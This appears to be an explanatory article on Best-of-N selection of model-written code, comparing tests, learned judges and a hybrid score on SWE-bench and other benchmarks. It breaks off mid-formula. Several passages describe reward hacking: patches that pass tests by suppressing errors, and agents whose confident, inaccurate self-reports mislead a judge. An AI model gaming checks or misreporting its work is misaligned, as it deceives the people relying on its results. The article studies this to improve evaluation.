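# Best-of-N code generation with combined test and reward-model scoring, and how it can be reward hacked

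## Generating many programs and submitting one

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. The system draws N answers to the same request, scores each one, and submits the one with the highest score. In programming, each answer, called a candidate, is a program or a patch (a set of edits to an existing code repository). The method suits code because a computer can run a program and check at least part of what it does. OpenAI's Codex Cloud, a service that runs coding agents on remote machines, lets a user request up to four independent attempts at one prompt and then pick the best (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N*).

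OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, as an example of a well-specified task. A user reported that the function kernS, which turns text into an algebraic expression, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code read a variable called kern before giving it a value. A coding agent is a language model running in a loop in which it can open files, run commands and edit code. Here, it receives the user's report and the repository.

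The system runs the agent N times, say four, on identical copies of the repository. A language model writes by sampling one fragment of text at a time from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely fragment, so the four runs would be nearly identical. Above zero the runs diverge, and a small early difference, such as which file the agent opens first, can lead to a quite different patch. Each run produces a trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, its commands and their outputs, ending with the final patch. For the SymPy bug, one patch might assign the variable in the right place, another might fix this input but break a different one, and a third might suppress the error and return nothing.

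A verifier, which is anything that accepts, rejects or scores candidates, then scores each patch, and the system submits the one with the highest score. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes methods that score each candidate separately from methods that compare candidates with each other. Separate scoring takes little compute and runs in parallel, but it works only if a given score means the same thing for every candidate. Comparing candidates doesn't require a common scale, but it takes more calls to the verifier.

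### Coverage and selected success

Coverage, often written pass@N, is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is correct. Selected success, or Best@N, is the probability that the submitted candidate is correct. Coverage can be much higher than selected success. Suppose a system generates four candidates, each correct with probability 0.3, independently of the others. All four fail with probability 0.7^4 ≈ 0.24, so coverage is about 0.76. If the system submits one of the four at random, it succeeds only 30% of the time, the same as if it had generated a single candidate.

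Any improvement on 30% therefore has to come from the verifier, and a perfect verifier would reach 76%. Studies of selection usually report both reference points. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), for example, compares each verifier's Best@K (K is the same as N here) with a uniformly random choice and with an "oracle" that selects using the benchmark's own grading tests. A verifier can do worse than a random choice if it tends to prefer some kind of wrong patch to the right one.

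The 76% figure holds only if every task is equally hard, and real tasks vary in difficulty. If attempts succeed 59% of the time on half of a benchmark's tasks and 1% of the time on the other half, a single attempt still succeeds 30% of the time on average, but extra candidates help much less. On the easier half, the first few attempts have usually produced a correct patch already, and on the harder half, each further attempt has only a 1% chance.

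| Candidates per task | Coverage if every task succeeds at 30% | Coverage if half succeed at 59% and half at 1% | Success of a random choice, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 51% | 30% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 57% | 30% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 82% | 30% |

If q is the chance that one attempt solves a given task, coverage over a benchmark is the average of 1 − (1 − q)^N across its tasks. This average is never higher than the result of applying the formula to the average q.

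### The repeated-sampling study of 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much coverage rises with very large numbers of samples. They used five sets of problems: two of mathematical word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), one of formal proofs, one of competitive programming, and SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from GitHub. For the first four, they drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models. Each SWE-bench Lite sample is a whole agent trajectory, which takes more compute, so they drew only 250 per issue, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

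Coverage rose smoothly on all five. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model covered 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. But the Pythia models, an older open family, solved no competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

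That 56% is coverage, meaning that Brown and colleagues counted an issue as solved if any of the 250 patches passed the benchmark's own tests. They treated code as a field where verification is automatic. This holds on a benchmark that comes with the right tests, but a programmer facing a new bug doesn't have them. Even on the benchmark, verification was imperfect, since 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that gave different results on repeated runs of the same patch.

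Brown and colleagues had no automatic check for the word problems, so they tried three ways of selecting an answer: the most common final answer, the answer scored highest by a reward model (a learned model that scores answers), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. With the smaller Llama model on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best selection method improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

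Voting stalls because a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand samples adds to coverage but never wins a vote. Voting in this form also helps little with patches, because two correct fixes seldom match line for line. The reward model's failure was more avoidable. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct GSM8K answers and found over 90% of them sound, even on problems the generating model rarely solved, so a better judge would have had sound reasoning to detect.

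*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) later explained the shape of the coverage curves. On any one problem, the chance that all N attempts fail shrinks exponentially with N. Over a whole benchmark, however, the negative logarithm of coverage (close to the share of problems still unsolved, once coverage is high) often shrinks only as a power of N, roughly N^(−b). The paper reanalysed the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems and found both patterns in the same data. The power law arises because a small group of problems with tiny success rates makes up nearly all of those left once the easier ones are solved. The paper shows mathematically that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of problems with success rate q behaves like q^(b−1) near zero.

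A model may have no chance of solving some tasks (q = 0). Coverage then levels off below 100%, however many candidates the system draws. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) calls this limit the blind-spot floor.

### What SWE-bench Verified measures

Much of the later evidence on selecting patches comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task is based on a resolved issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch. OpenAI chose the tasks by having 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewers per task, and discarding those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

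A patch resolves the task only if it passes two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' own fix. For the SymPy bug, the relevant line checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The pass-to-pass tests are regression tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass to show that the patch has not broken something else.

The agent sees neither group, and in a fair experiment neither does the selector. The fail-to-pass tests were added with the human fix, so they don't exist yet when someone needs a patch. A selector with access to them would achieve coverage, but that result would be useless to a working programmer. Evaluators run the hidden tests afterwards, on the submitted patch to measure selected success and on all N to measure coverage. The selector can still run the tests already in the repository, since anyone can. Evaluators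 also have to guard against subtler leaks. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, says on its *SWE-bench Verified* benchmark page that it cuts off network access and deletes the repository history from after the issue, so that an agent cannot look up the human solution.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Mostly, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, so each had seen part of the benchmark in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench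 Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after estimating, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

These problems partly undermine research on selection. Overly strict tests lower measured coverage and cause some good choices to be recorded as mistakes. Memory of the fixes could inflate a judge's score, because the judge may recognise the right patch without having assessed it. Comparing two selectors on the same candidates is safer than relying on either one's absolute score, because both are graded by the same faulty tests.

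With that caution, recent figures show a much smaller gap between coverage and selected success than in 2024. Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, eight times on each task. A single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks, coverage across eight attempts was 79.0%, and the programs their selector chose solved 76.4%. Selection therefore achieved 9.4 points of the possible 12-point gain over a single attempt, or 78%. Doubling the number of candidates to sixteen raised coverage by only 0.2 points.

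*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports higher coverage than the first experiment, but its selector recovered a smaller share of the possible gain. Each task had three candidates, one from each of three models, which averaged 76.1% alone. Coverage was 84.4% and selected success was 78.2%, so the selector recovered about a quarter of the possible gain. The two experiments used different models, judges and numbers of candidates, so comparing their results does not show which selector is better.

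Another experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues is a cleaner comparison because they kept the pool of candidates fixed and gave the judge access to the repository. Selected success rose from 67.0% to 69.6% with coverage unchanged at 79.2%, so the information available to the judge matters separately from the candidates the generator produces.

### Selecting, training and revising

Best-of-N uses scores to choose among finished attempts without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* notes that scoring verifiers can serve both purposes. If the verifier is flawed, best-of-N can only select bad candidates that the model already produces, even if rarely, while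 training on the same scores can make such candidates common.

In revision, an agent improves a single answer by running its patch, reading the error message and editing the patch, so each version depends on the one before. Best-of-N generates its N candidates independently. In practice the two are combined, since a trajectory usually contains many rounds of revision and Best-of-N chooses among the final patches.

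### Running the code and judging it

A selector that cannot see the hidden tests can evaluate a candidate patch in two ways. It can compute a test score by running the patch against tests already in the repository or new ones that a model writes for the reported bug. It can also give the patch, and perhaps the whole trajectory, to a judge, which estimates from the text whether the fix is right.

Anthropic used both tests and a scoring model in results it announced for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. It sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke visible regression tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 77.2% for a single attempt to 82.0%. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or how often at least one was correct, so it is unknown how much of the possible gain this method achieved.

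Test results and judge scores can both mislead. SymPy's developers added a test for the crashing input only when they fixed the bug, so a patch that suppressed the error and returned nothing might well have passed every existing test. A judge might have caught that patch and then preferred a tidy, well-explained one that was also wrong. Wrong candidates that pass the checks limit how often the selected program is correct, and a larger N gives more chances of drawing a candidate that scores well by exploiting those checks. Adding a judge to the tests helps to the extent that the two make mistakes on different candidates. If both rate the same wrong patch highest, a combined score will still rank it first.

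## What a test score and a judge's score each measure

A test runs a candidate program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The simplest test score is the number of tests the candidate passes. For candidate i and M tests, this is r_i1 + r_i2 + … + r_iM, where r_ij is 1 if the candidate passes test j and 0 if it fails. This score measures how the program behaved on M inputs, while a judge's score is a prediction based on programs in the judge's training data. Both scores only estimate whether the program is correct on every input that matters, which is what users want.

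### What a pass shows

Many programming problems include a few sample inputs and outputs in their descriptions, which serve as public tests. They are nearly always right, since the problem's author wrote them, but they cover few and mostly simple inputs. A candidate that passes them has the required format and handles the ordinary case. The generating model has also seen these examples, so it could write a program that only returns the listed outputs for the listed inputs. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) deleted such examples from their prompts so that the model would not see real tests.

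Passing a repository's regression tests is no evidence that the new bug is gone, since even an empty patch to SymPy would pass all of them. Failing them is stronger evidence that a patch is wrong, although a correct fix sometimes has to change behaviour that an old test checks for. How much these tests cover depends on how often the project's developers add to them. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 365,000 small pull requests (proposed code changes) from Python projects with at least 500 GitHub stars. Only 28.11% of them included changes to tests.

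Reproduction tests check whether a patch fixes the reported bug. A model reads the report and writes a test that should fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. The selector can confirm that the test fails on the old code, but it can't confirm that the test passes on a correct fix because it doesn't have one. For the SymPy bug, a test might call kernS on "(2*x)/(x-1)" and check only that nothing crashes. That test would fail on the old code but accept the patch that suppresses the error and returns nothing. A test that compares the result with 2*x/(x-1) would reject that patch. Failing on the old code is weak evidence that a test is good, since a test with a misspelt import fails on the old code and on every patch.

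When the task is to write a new function, there is no existing code to run to get a test's expected output. A model then writes both the input and the expected output, and it can get the output wrong for the same reasons it writes wrong programs.

A test is wrong if a correct program fails it. Chen and colleagues call a wrong test "toxic" if at least one of the generated programs passes it. A wrong test that every candidate fails leaves the ranking unchanged, but a toxic test gives a point to an incorrect program and withholds it from a correct one. A correct test that every candidate passes also leaves the ranking unchanged, because only tests on which the candidates differ can affect which one comes first.

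### CodeT and agreement

CodeT, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2022, was an early method for dealing with wrong tests. For each problem, a language model wrote 100 programs and, separately, up to 500 tests. CodeT ran every program on every test and grouped together the programs that passed exactly the same tests. It then multiplied each group's number of programs by the number of tests they passed, and submitted a program from the group with the highest score.

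Suppose the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, and a third passes four. CodeT multiplies the number of programs by the number of tests they pass, so the pair scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the third program scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT therefore picks one of the pair, even though the third program passed more tests. In one case from the experiments, 61 correct programs that passed 218 tests beat 30 programs that passed 226 but mishandled a boundary condition.

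On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, CodeT raised the success rate of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%. On competition problems, the rate rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%. Better tests also helped weaker models. InCoder, a small open model, solved 34.4% of problems on the MBPP benchmark when CodeT used InCoder's own tests, and 50.3% when code-davinci-002 wrote the tests for the same programs.

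CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs are wrong in different ways, so they seldom pass the same set of tests by chance. Both assumptions fail when the model misunderstands the problem. One HumanEval task asks for a sort whose direction depends on the sum of a list's first and last values. Four programs summed the whole list instead, three correctly summed only the first and last values, and CodeT ranked the four first. On 53 of the 164 problems, the model code-cushman-001 generated a correct program that CodeT did not place in the top group. Chen and colleagues found that in most of these cases the model had misunderstood the problem.

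Researchers still use the idea. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) includes CodeT as a baseline, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to discard invalid tests from a generated suite.

### Writing more tests

A simpler approach is to write many tests and pick the program that passes the most. When a correct program is compared with an incorrect one, only the tests on which their results differ affect the choice. If each of these tests independently favours the correct program with probability 0.6, a majority of 101 tests favours it about 98% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority favours it only about 2% of the time. More tests therefore amplify the test writer's existing tendency on that problem, whether it is right or wrong. Tests from one model also share mistakes, so the gains are smaller than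 this calculation suggests.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, measured the effect of using more tests on HumanEval Plus, a version of HumanEval with more thorough hidden tests. They generated 200 programs and 100 tests per problem. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, using more of them raised success by about 11 points for programs by Llama 3 8B and 5 points for those by the larger Llama 3 70B. The improvement was greatest on hard problems.

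CodeRM-8B is a small model trained to write tests. Its training examples were tests that a known correct solution passed and that wrong programs from a weaker model failed. Using its tests to choose among 100 programs written by Llama 3 8B raised the success rate from 53.6% to 72.0%, compared with 65.3% for CodeT. Tests written by Llama 3.1 70B did equally well with the same voting rule, so CodeRM-8B's main advantage is that it is almost nine times smaller. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set of recent problems, the success rate rose only from 12.0% to 15.2%.

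More tests made the choice worse on 9.8% of the problems in HumanEval Plus, and on 37% of those in the hardest fifth. Ma and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it can happen without a program that exploits the tests. The calculation above predicts it when the wrong program passes most of the tests that separate it from the right one.

With a single test written by CodeRM-8B, 11.2% of the programs that passed were wrong. With 100 tests and selection by vote, 16.5% of the accepted programs were wrong, even though overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 80.5%. This is probably partly because a single test can reject every candidate, while the vote accepts whichever candidates pass the most tests, even if every candidate is wrong.

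### Searching for inputs that separate the candidates

In competitive programming, working out the expected output for a difficult input can be as hard as solving the problem. An alternative is to generate only inputs, run every candidate program on them and compare the outputs. A program gets one vote for each input on which it returns the most common output, and the program with the most votes is selected. However, random inputs seldom reach the corner cases where a correct and an incorrect program differ. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) found that, on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), 16 inputs from the benchmark's own tests led to better choices than 64 random ones.

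The Agentic Verifier is an agent that looks for inputs on which two candidate programs produce different outputs. It receives the problem and both programs, runs them on inputs it creates, and then writes a short program to generate a valid input on which they should differ. During reinforcement learning, its reward was 1 if the outputs differed, 0 if they matched, and −1 if the input broke the problem's rules. Computing this reward doesn't require knowing which program is correct.

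The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each method chose among 64 programs written by Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. The last two rows use the output vote. The general reward model is a judge that other researchers trained on preferences between answers, without focusing specifically on these problems.

| How the program was chosen | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | CodeForces |
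|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.8 | 66.2 | 28.9 | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| General reward model | 61.9 | 68.0 | 29.3 | 13.6 | 32.8 |
| CodeT | 69.8 | 70.5 | 32.1 | 21.3 | 40.1 |
| Most generated tests passed (CodeRM's rule) | 68.4 | 71.4 | 31.3 | 18.5 | 42.3 |
| Random inputs | 70.2 | 70.4 | 34.1 | 22.2 | 40.1 |
| Agentic Verifier | 74.5 | 73.7 | 34.9 | 25.8 | 46.4 |

The agent's inputs gave the best result on all five benchmarks, though the lead on OJBench was less than a point. The CodeForces result deserves some caution because the researchers built that benchmark's tests with the same procedure they used for the agent's training data. Every method that runs code had 512 tests or inputs per problem, but the agent uses a whole multi-step run for each input, so it needs far more compute than a random generator.

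Agentic Verifier supplies tests that are useful in the sense defined earlier, because the candidates' outputs differ on them. The vote still determines which output is treated as correct. If most candidates share a mistake, each input that exposes it increases their lead over the correct minority.

### How a judge turns text into a score

The general reward model in the table did worse than random choice on three of the five benchmarks. Judges for code therefore usually predict whether a candidate will pass the hidden tests, which is a narrower task than predicting which answer people would prefer.

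The most common design treats the judge as a classifier. The model reads the task and the agent's trajectory, and the prompt asks it to answer YES or NO. Instead of taking the answer itself, the system reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words and computes

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.42 and NO 0.28, the score is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.6. Dividing by the sum leaves out the probability given to other words. The score is continuous, so two candidates rarely tie.

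*FunDM* (Panchal, 2026) tested this design with Qwen3-8B, a small open model with no special training as a judge of code. The test set held 100 GitHub tasks, nearly all with eight agent runs each, and every task had both passing and failing runs. Picking a run at random would solve 54.9 tasks on average, and the judge's choices solved 74. A perfect selector would solve all 100, so the judge achieved 42% of the possible gain over random choice.

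Developers can also train the classifier on trajectories with known outcomes. Xu and colleagues object that this ties the classifier to the working style of the agent in its training data, so it may misjudge other agents.

A second design replaces the YES/NO question with a regression head, a small added layer that outputs a number directly. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes such a judge for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The developers ran the agent on training tasks and tested each final patch. They gave the last step of each run a target value of 1 if the patch passed all the tests and 0 otherwise, and gave each earlier step 0.99 times the value of the step after it. The step 50 places before the end of a successful run therefore has a target of 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61, and every step of a failed run has a target of 0.

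The rule ignores whether a step was wise, so a pointless command in a successful run gets nearly the same value as the decisive edit next to it. The judge can still learn something about individual steps from many runs, because situations that usually end in failure will mostly have targets of 0. The developers used the trained judge, a version of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, to rank finished attempts for selection. Success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. Wang doesn't report how often at least one of the five was correct, so we don't know how much of the possible gain the judge achieved.

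R4P, the judge that Xu and colleagues built, compares candidates with one another. It takes the issue and four patches as input, writes out its reasoning about them, and lists the patches it classifies as correct. It doesn't receive the trajectories or run any code. In training, its reward was the share of the four patches it classified correctly.

Comparing patches helps a judge because one patch can reveal what another is missing. If one patch reads a dictionary entry directly and another uses a lookup that tolerates missing entries, the difference draws attention to the missing-entry case, which a judge might overlook if it saw only one of the patches. Before any special training, the 32-billion-parameter model behind R4P classified 55.9% of patches correctly when it judged them one at a time and 61.9% when it judged them in groups of four. Judges that saw one patch at a time tended to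 approve too many.

After training, R4P correctly classified 72.2% of 1,340 patches, about half of which were correct. Its accuracy was close to that of OpenAI's o3 (71.5%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (72.7%). Xu and colleagues then used R4P to choose among 16 patches per task from their own simple agent. R4P discarded the patches it classified as wrong and then picked one of the rest, which raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 26.2% to 32.8%. It took under a second per patch, while running the tests took about 50 seconds.

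### Where the training labels come from

R4P and the first OpenHands judge both learned from test results. Their labels record whether a patch passed a certain set of tests, which is not quite the same as whether it was correct. Broken patches are marked as correct if the tests miss a bug, and sound patches are marked as wrong if the tests are too strict. The judge can learn both errors and repeat them on new tasks where nobody runs those tests.

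Even established benchmarks contain such mislabelled programs. For one competition problem, two programs passed the benchmark's tests, but Agentic Verifier found a valid list of seven numbers for which one returned 159 and the other 167. At least one program is wrong, but a judge trained on those test results would learn to approve both.

A later OpenHands project, *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looked for labels outside the tests. The researchers collected records of real users working with the agent and measured "code survival", the fraction of the agent's lines that remained in the version the developers merged. Only 4% of about 152,000 pieces of work had this label. To learn from the rest, the researchers had o3 mark each piece for up to 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user, and trained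 the judge to predict both code survival and these features.

Code survival is also an imperfect measure of quality, since developers merge code with bugs and rewrite code that works, but its errors differ from those of a test suite. A judge trained only on benchmark runs with test labels did no better than chance at predicting which code would survive.

### Measuring a judge

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts when the system treats every score above some threshold, often 0.5, as a YES. It depends heavily on the mix of correct and wrong candidates. In the data Xu and colleagues collected to train R4P, only 30% of the patches were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have been 70% accurate but useless for selection. They removed some of the wrong patches to balance the set.

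AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct candidate scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, counting a tie as half. A judge whose scores are unrelated to correctness has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. The two candidates can come from anywhere in the benchmark (pooled AUC) or always from the same task (within-task AUC). Panchal reports a within-task AUC of 0.76 for Qwen3-8B.

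A judge is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the candidates it scores 0.8 are correct. Calibration matters when a system uses a score by itself, for example to stop generating candidates once one looks good enough. It doesn't help a system choose among a fixed set of candidates, because that choice depends only on the order of the scores. Developers often recalibrate a judge by applying an increasing function to its scores, which leaves their order unchanged.

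Top-1 selection is selected success, so it measures the choice directly. As a formula, the share of the possible gain is

(selected success − random success) / (coverage − random success).

The other measures can look good even when this one is very poor. In the invented example below, a judge scores four candidates for an easy task and four for a hard one.

| Candidate | Easy task: score | Easy task: correct? | Hard task: score | Hard task: correct? |
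|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | no | 0.35 | no |
| 2 | 0.80 | yes | 0.30 | yes |
| 3 | 0.75 | yes | 0.20 | no |
| 4 | 0.70 | yes | 0.10 | no |

With a threshold of 0.5, six of the judge's eight verdicts are right, an accuracy of 75%. There are 16 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong candidate, and the judge scores the correct one higher in 11 of them, for a pooled AUC of 0.69. Its calibration is also good. Its scores average 0.79 on the easy task, where 75% of candidates are correct, and 0.24 on the hard task, where 25% are. But the candidate it scores highest is wrong on both tasks, while a random choice would be right on one of the two on average.

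This judge has learned which task is easy, which accounts for most of the 11 pairs it orders correctly. Nine of them match a correct candidate from the easy task with a wrong one from the hard task. Best-of-N only compares candidates for the same task, and there the judge correctly orders none of the three pairs on the easy task and two of the three on the hard one.

### When overall agreement hides poor choices

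Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found this pattern in chat answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation across all the answers was 0.47, which many developers would consider adequate. But choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the possible gain over a random choice.

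GPT-5's scores and the reference scores agreed mostly on which prompts scored higher. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

Frequent ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in about two thirds of comparisons. Landesberg gives an example with four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks at random and gets an average quality of about 0.74 instead of 0.90. In a smaller experiment, averaging five separate scores per answer removed most ties for first place but raised the rate of correct choices only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

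Asking GPT-5 to compare answers directly had mixed results. With two answers, comparison raised the share of the possible gain captured from 21% to 61%. With four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. GPT-5 captured 69% of the possible gain with comparison and 80% with separate scoring on 40 prompts, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini captured 12% and 26% on 100 prompts. Across five judges, recalibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed the quality of the choices, as the theory predicts.

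The choice of test set can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart. Some judges could tell apart answers to the same prompt, as selection requires. GPT-5.2, for example, had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 on a sample of 500 prompts and achieved 69% of the possible gain.

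The 21% figure comes from chat answers, whose quality varies by degree, so it is weak evidence of how well a judge would choose patches. Landesberg's additional test on mathematics problems is closer to code, because each answer is either right or wrong. Differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variance in correctness in that test, so the judge had less opportunity to appear accurate by recognising easy problems. The judge still achieved only 30% of the possible gain.

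In the later OpenHands project, Wang and colleagues tested their judges on 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks, each with eight attempts that included both successes and failures. A judge trained only on benchmark runs had an AUC of 0.59, somewhat better than chance, but the attempts it chose succeeded 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. The judge trained on code survival and behavioural features had only a slightly higher AUC, 0.62, but the attempts it chose succeeded 73.8% of the time.

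The judge's performance seems to have depended on which models produced the candidates. Four of the eight attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark-trained judge did 3.9 points better than a random choice among Sonnet's attempts, 8.8 points worse among Opus's, and 12.3 points worse when it chose from all eight. A developer who changes the model or mixes several therefore needs to evaluate the judge again, even if it worked on one model's candidates.

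## How the two scores are combined

Tests often give a correct patch and a wrong one the same score. A judge can nearly always rank one above the other, but sometimes for reasons unrelated to whether the code works. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured both scores on the same patches, examined the errors in each, and built a hybrid score meant to avoid them.

### Three models and 26 candidates

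The experiment used three models, all trained from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. The coding agent has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 3,321 successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on repositories that don't appear in SWE-bench. With one attempt per problem, it solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified.

The test writer is also a 32-billion-parameter agent. It reads the repository's existing tests, writes new ones for the reported bug, runs them, and outputs a script of ten tests. The judge has 14 billion parameters. It reads the issue, the whole trajectory and the final patch, and produces the YES/NO score described above. It was trained on 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful.

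A patch's test score is the number of generated tests it passes, unless another candidate passes more of the repository's regression tests, in which case the score is 0. The cut-off is relative because some regression tests may fail for every candidate, for example when any real fix has to change the behaviour they check. Requiring patches to pass every regression test would then eliminate all of them, whereas the relative cut-off always keeps at least one. However, a correct patch that rightly changes old behaviour still scores 0 if a wrong patch passes more regression tests by leaving that behaviour unchanged.

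For each task, the agent made one attempt at temperature 0 and 25 at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.9. At least one of the 26 candidates was correct for 64.4% of tasks. Selecting by the test score alone gave a correct patch for 43.7% of tasks, and selecting by the judge alone gave one for 42.8%. Both rates levelled off well before the 26th candidate. If random selection is assumed to match the single-attempt rate of 34.4%, each method captured only about 30% of the possible gain over random selection.

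### Why each score stalled near 43%

To find out what was wrong with the tests, Jain and colleagues checked which correct and wrong patches for a task passed each generated test. A test counts as distinguishing if at least one patch from one group passes it and none from the other group does. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests were distinguishing.

This definition is demanding. If ten out of eleven wrong patches fail a test but the eleventh passes along with a correct patch, the test doesn't count. The eleventh patch matters most for selection because the test doesn't separate it from the correct one. For example, the crash-only test for the SymPy bug doesn't count because it leaves the correct patch tied with the one that suppresses the error.

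Most of the generated tests were faulty in one of two ways. Some passed on the old code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Others failed even on the human developers' fix, mainly because the test had a bug or raised an exception. The appendix to *R2E-Gym* prints a script written for an issue about error messages in Django, a Python web framework. Most of its test cases stopped on errors that the script didn't handle, so they couldn't show whether a patch worked.

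Toxic tests, which at least one wrong patch passes and every correct patch fails, were rarer. On a small share of tasks, up to 10% of the tests were toxic. Toxic tests also count as distinguishing tests, so on those tasks they make up a good part of an already small group. If one test out of ten favours the correct patch and another is toxic, the two cancel out. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* lists the same two weaknesses, and *SWE-RM*, which presents a judge for coding agents, argues that tests can't rank two trajectories that both succeed or both fail.

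The judge's problem was the evidence it used. Jain and colleagues retrained it with parts of its input missing:

| What the judge read | Accuracy of its verdicts | Selected success, 26 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The patch alone determines whether the task is solved, yet a judge model given only the patch did little better than a random choice. Jain and colleagues conclude that when the judge saw more than the patch, it relied heavily on other cues, above all the agent's commentary. They also examined a case in which the judge wrongly approved a patch for a SymPy issue about permutation groups. The passages that received the most attention inside the model included one that began "Great! The fix works." and a closing checklist in which the agent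 claimed to have reproduced the issue and handled the edge cases.

The table supports a milder conclusion than that example does. Removing the agent's thoughts lowered the success rate by 1.4 points, while removing the whole trajectory lowered it by 5.2. The trajectory also contains the commands the agent ran and their output, which are real evidence about the patch. If the thoughts had been purely misleading, removing them should have raised the success rate. On average, a confident agent was more often right, but a judge that reads the agent's thoughts has no independent way to catch the cases where the agent was confident and wrong.

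### The hybrid rule

The hybrid score works in three steps:

1. Keep the n candidates with the highest judge scores and discard the others.
2. Among those n, set the test score to 0 for any candidate that passes fewer regression tests than the best of them.
3. Add each candidate's test score to its judge score, which lies between 0 and 1, and submit the candidate with the highest total.

In symbols, the total for candidate k is

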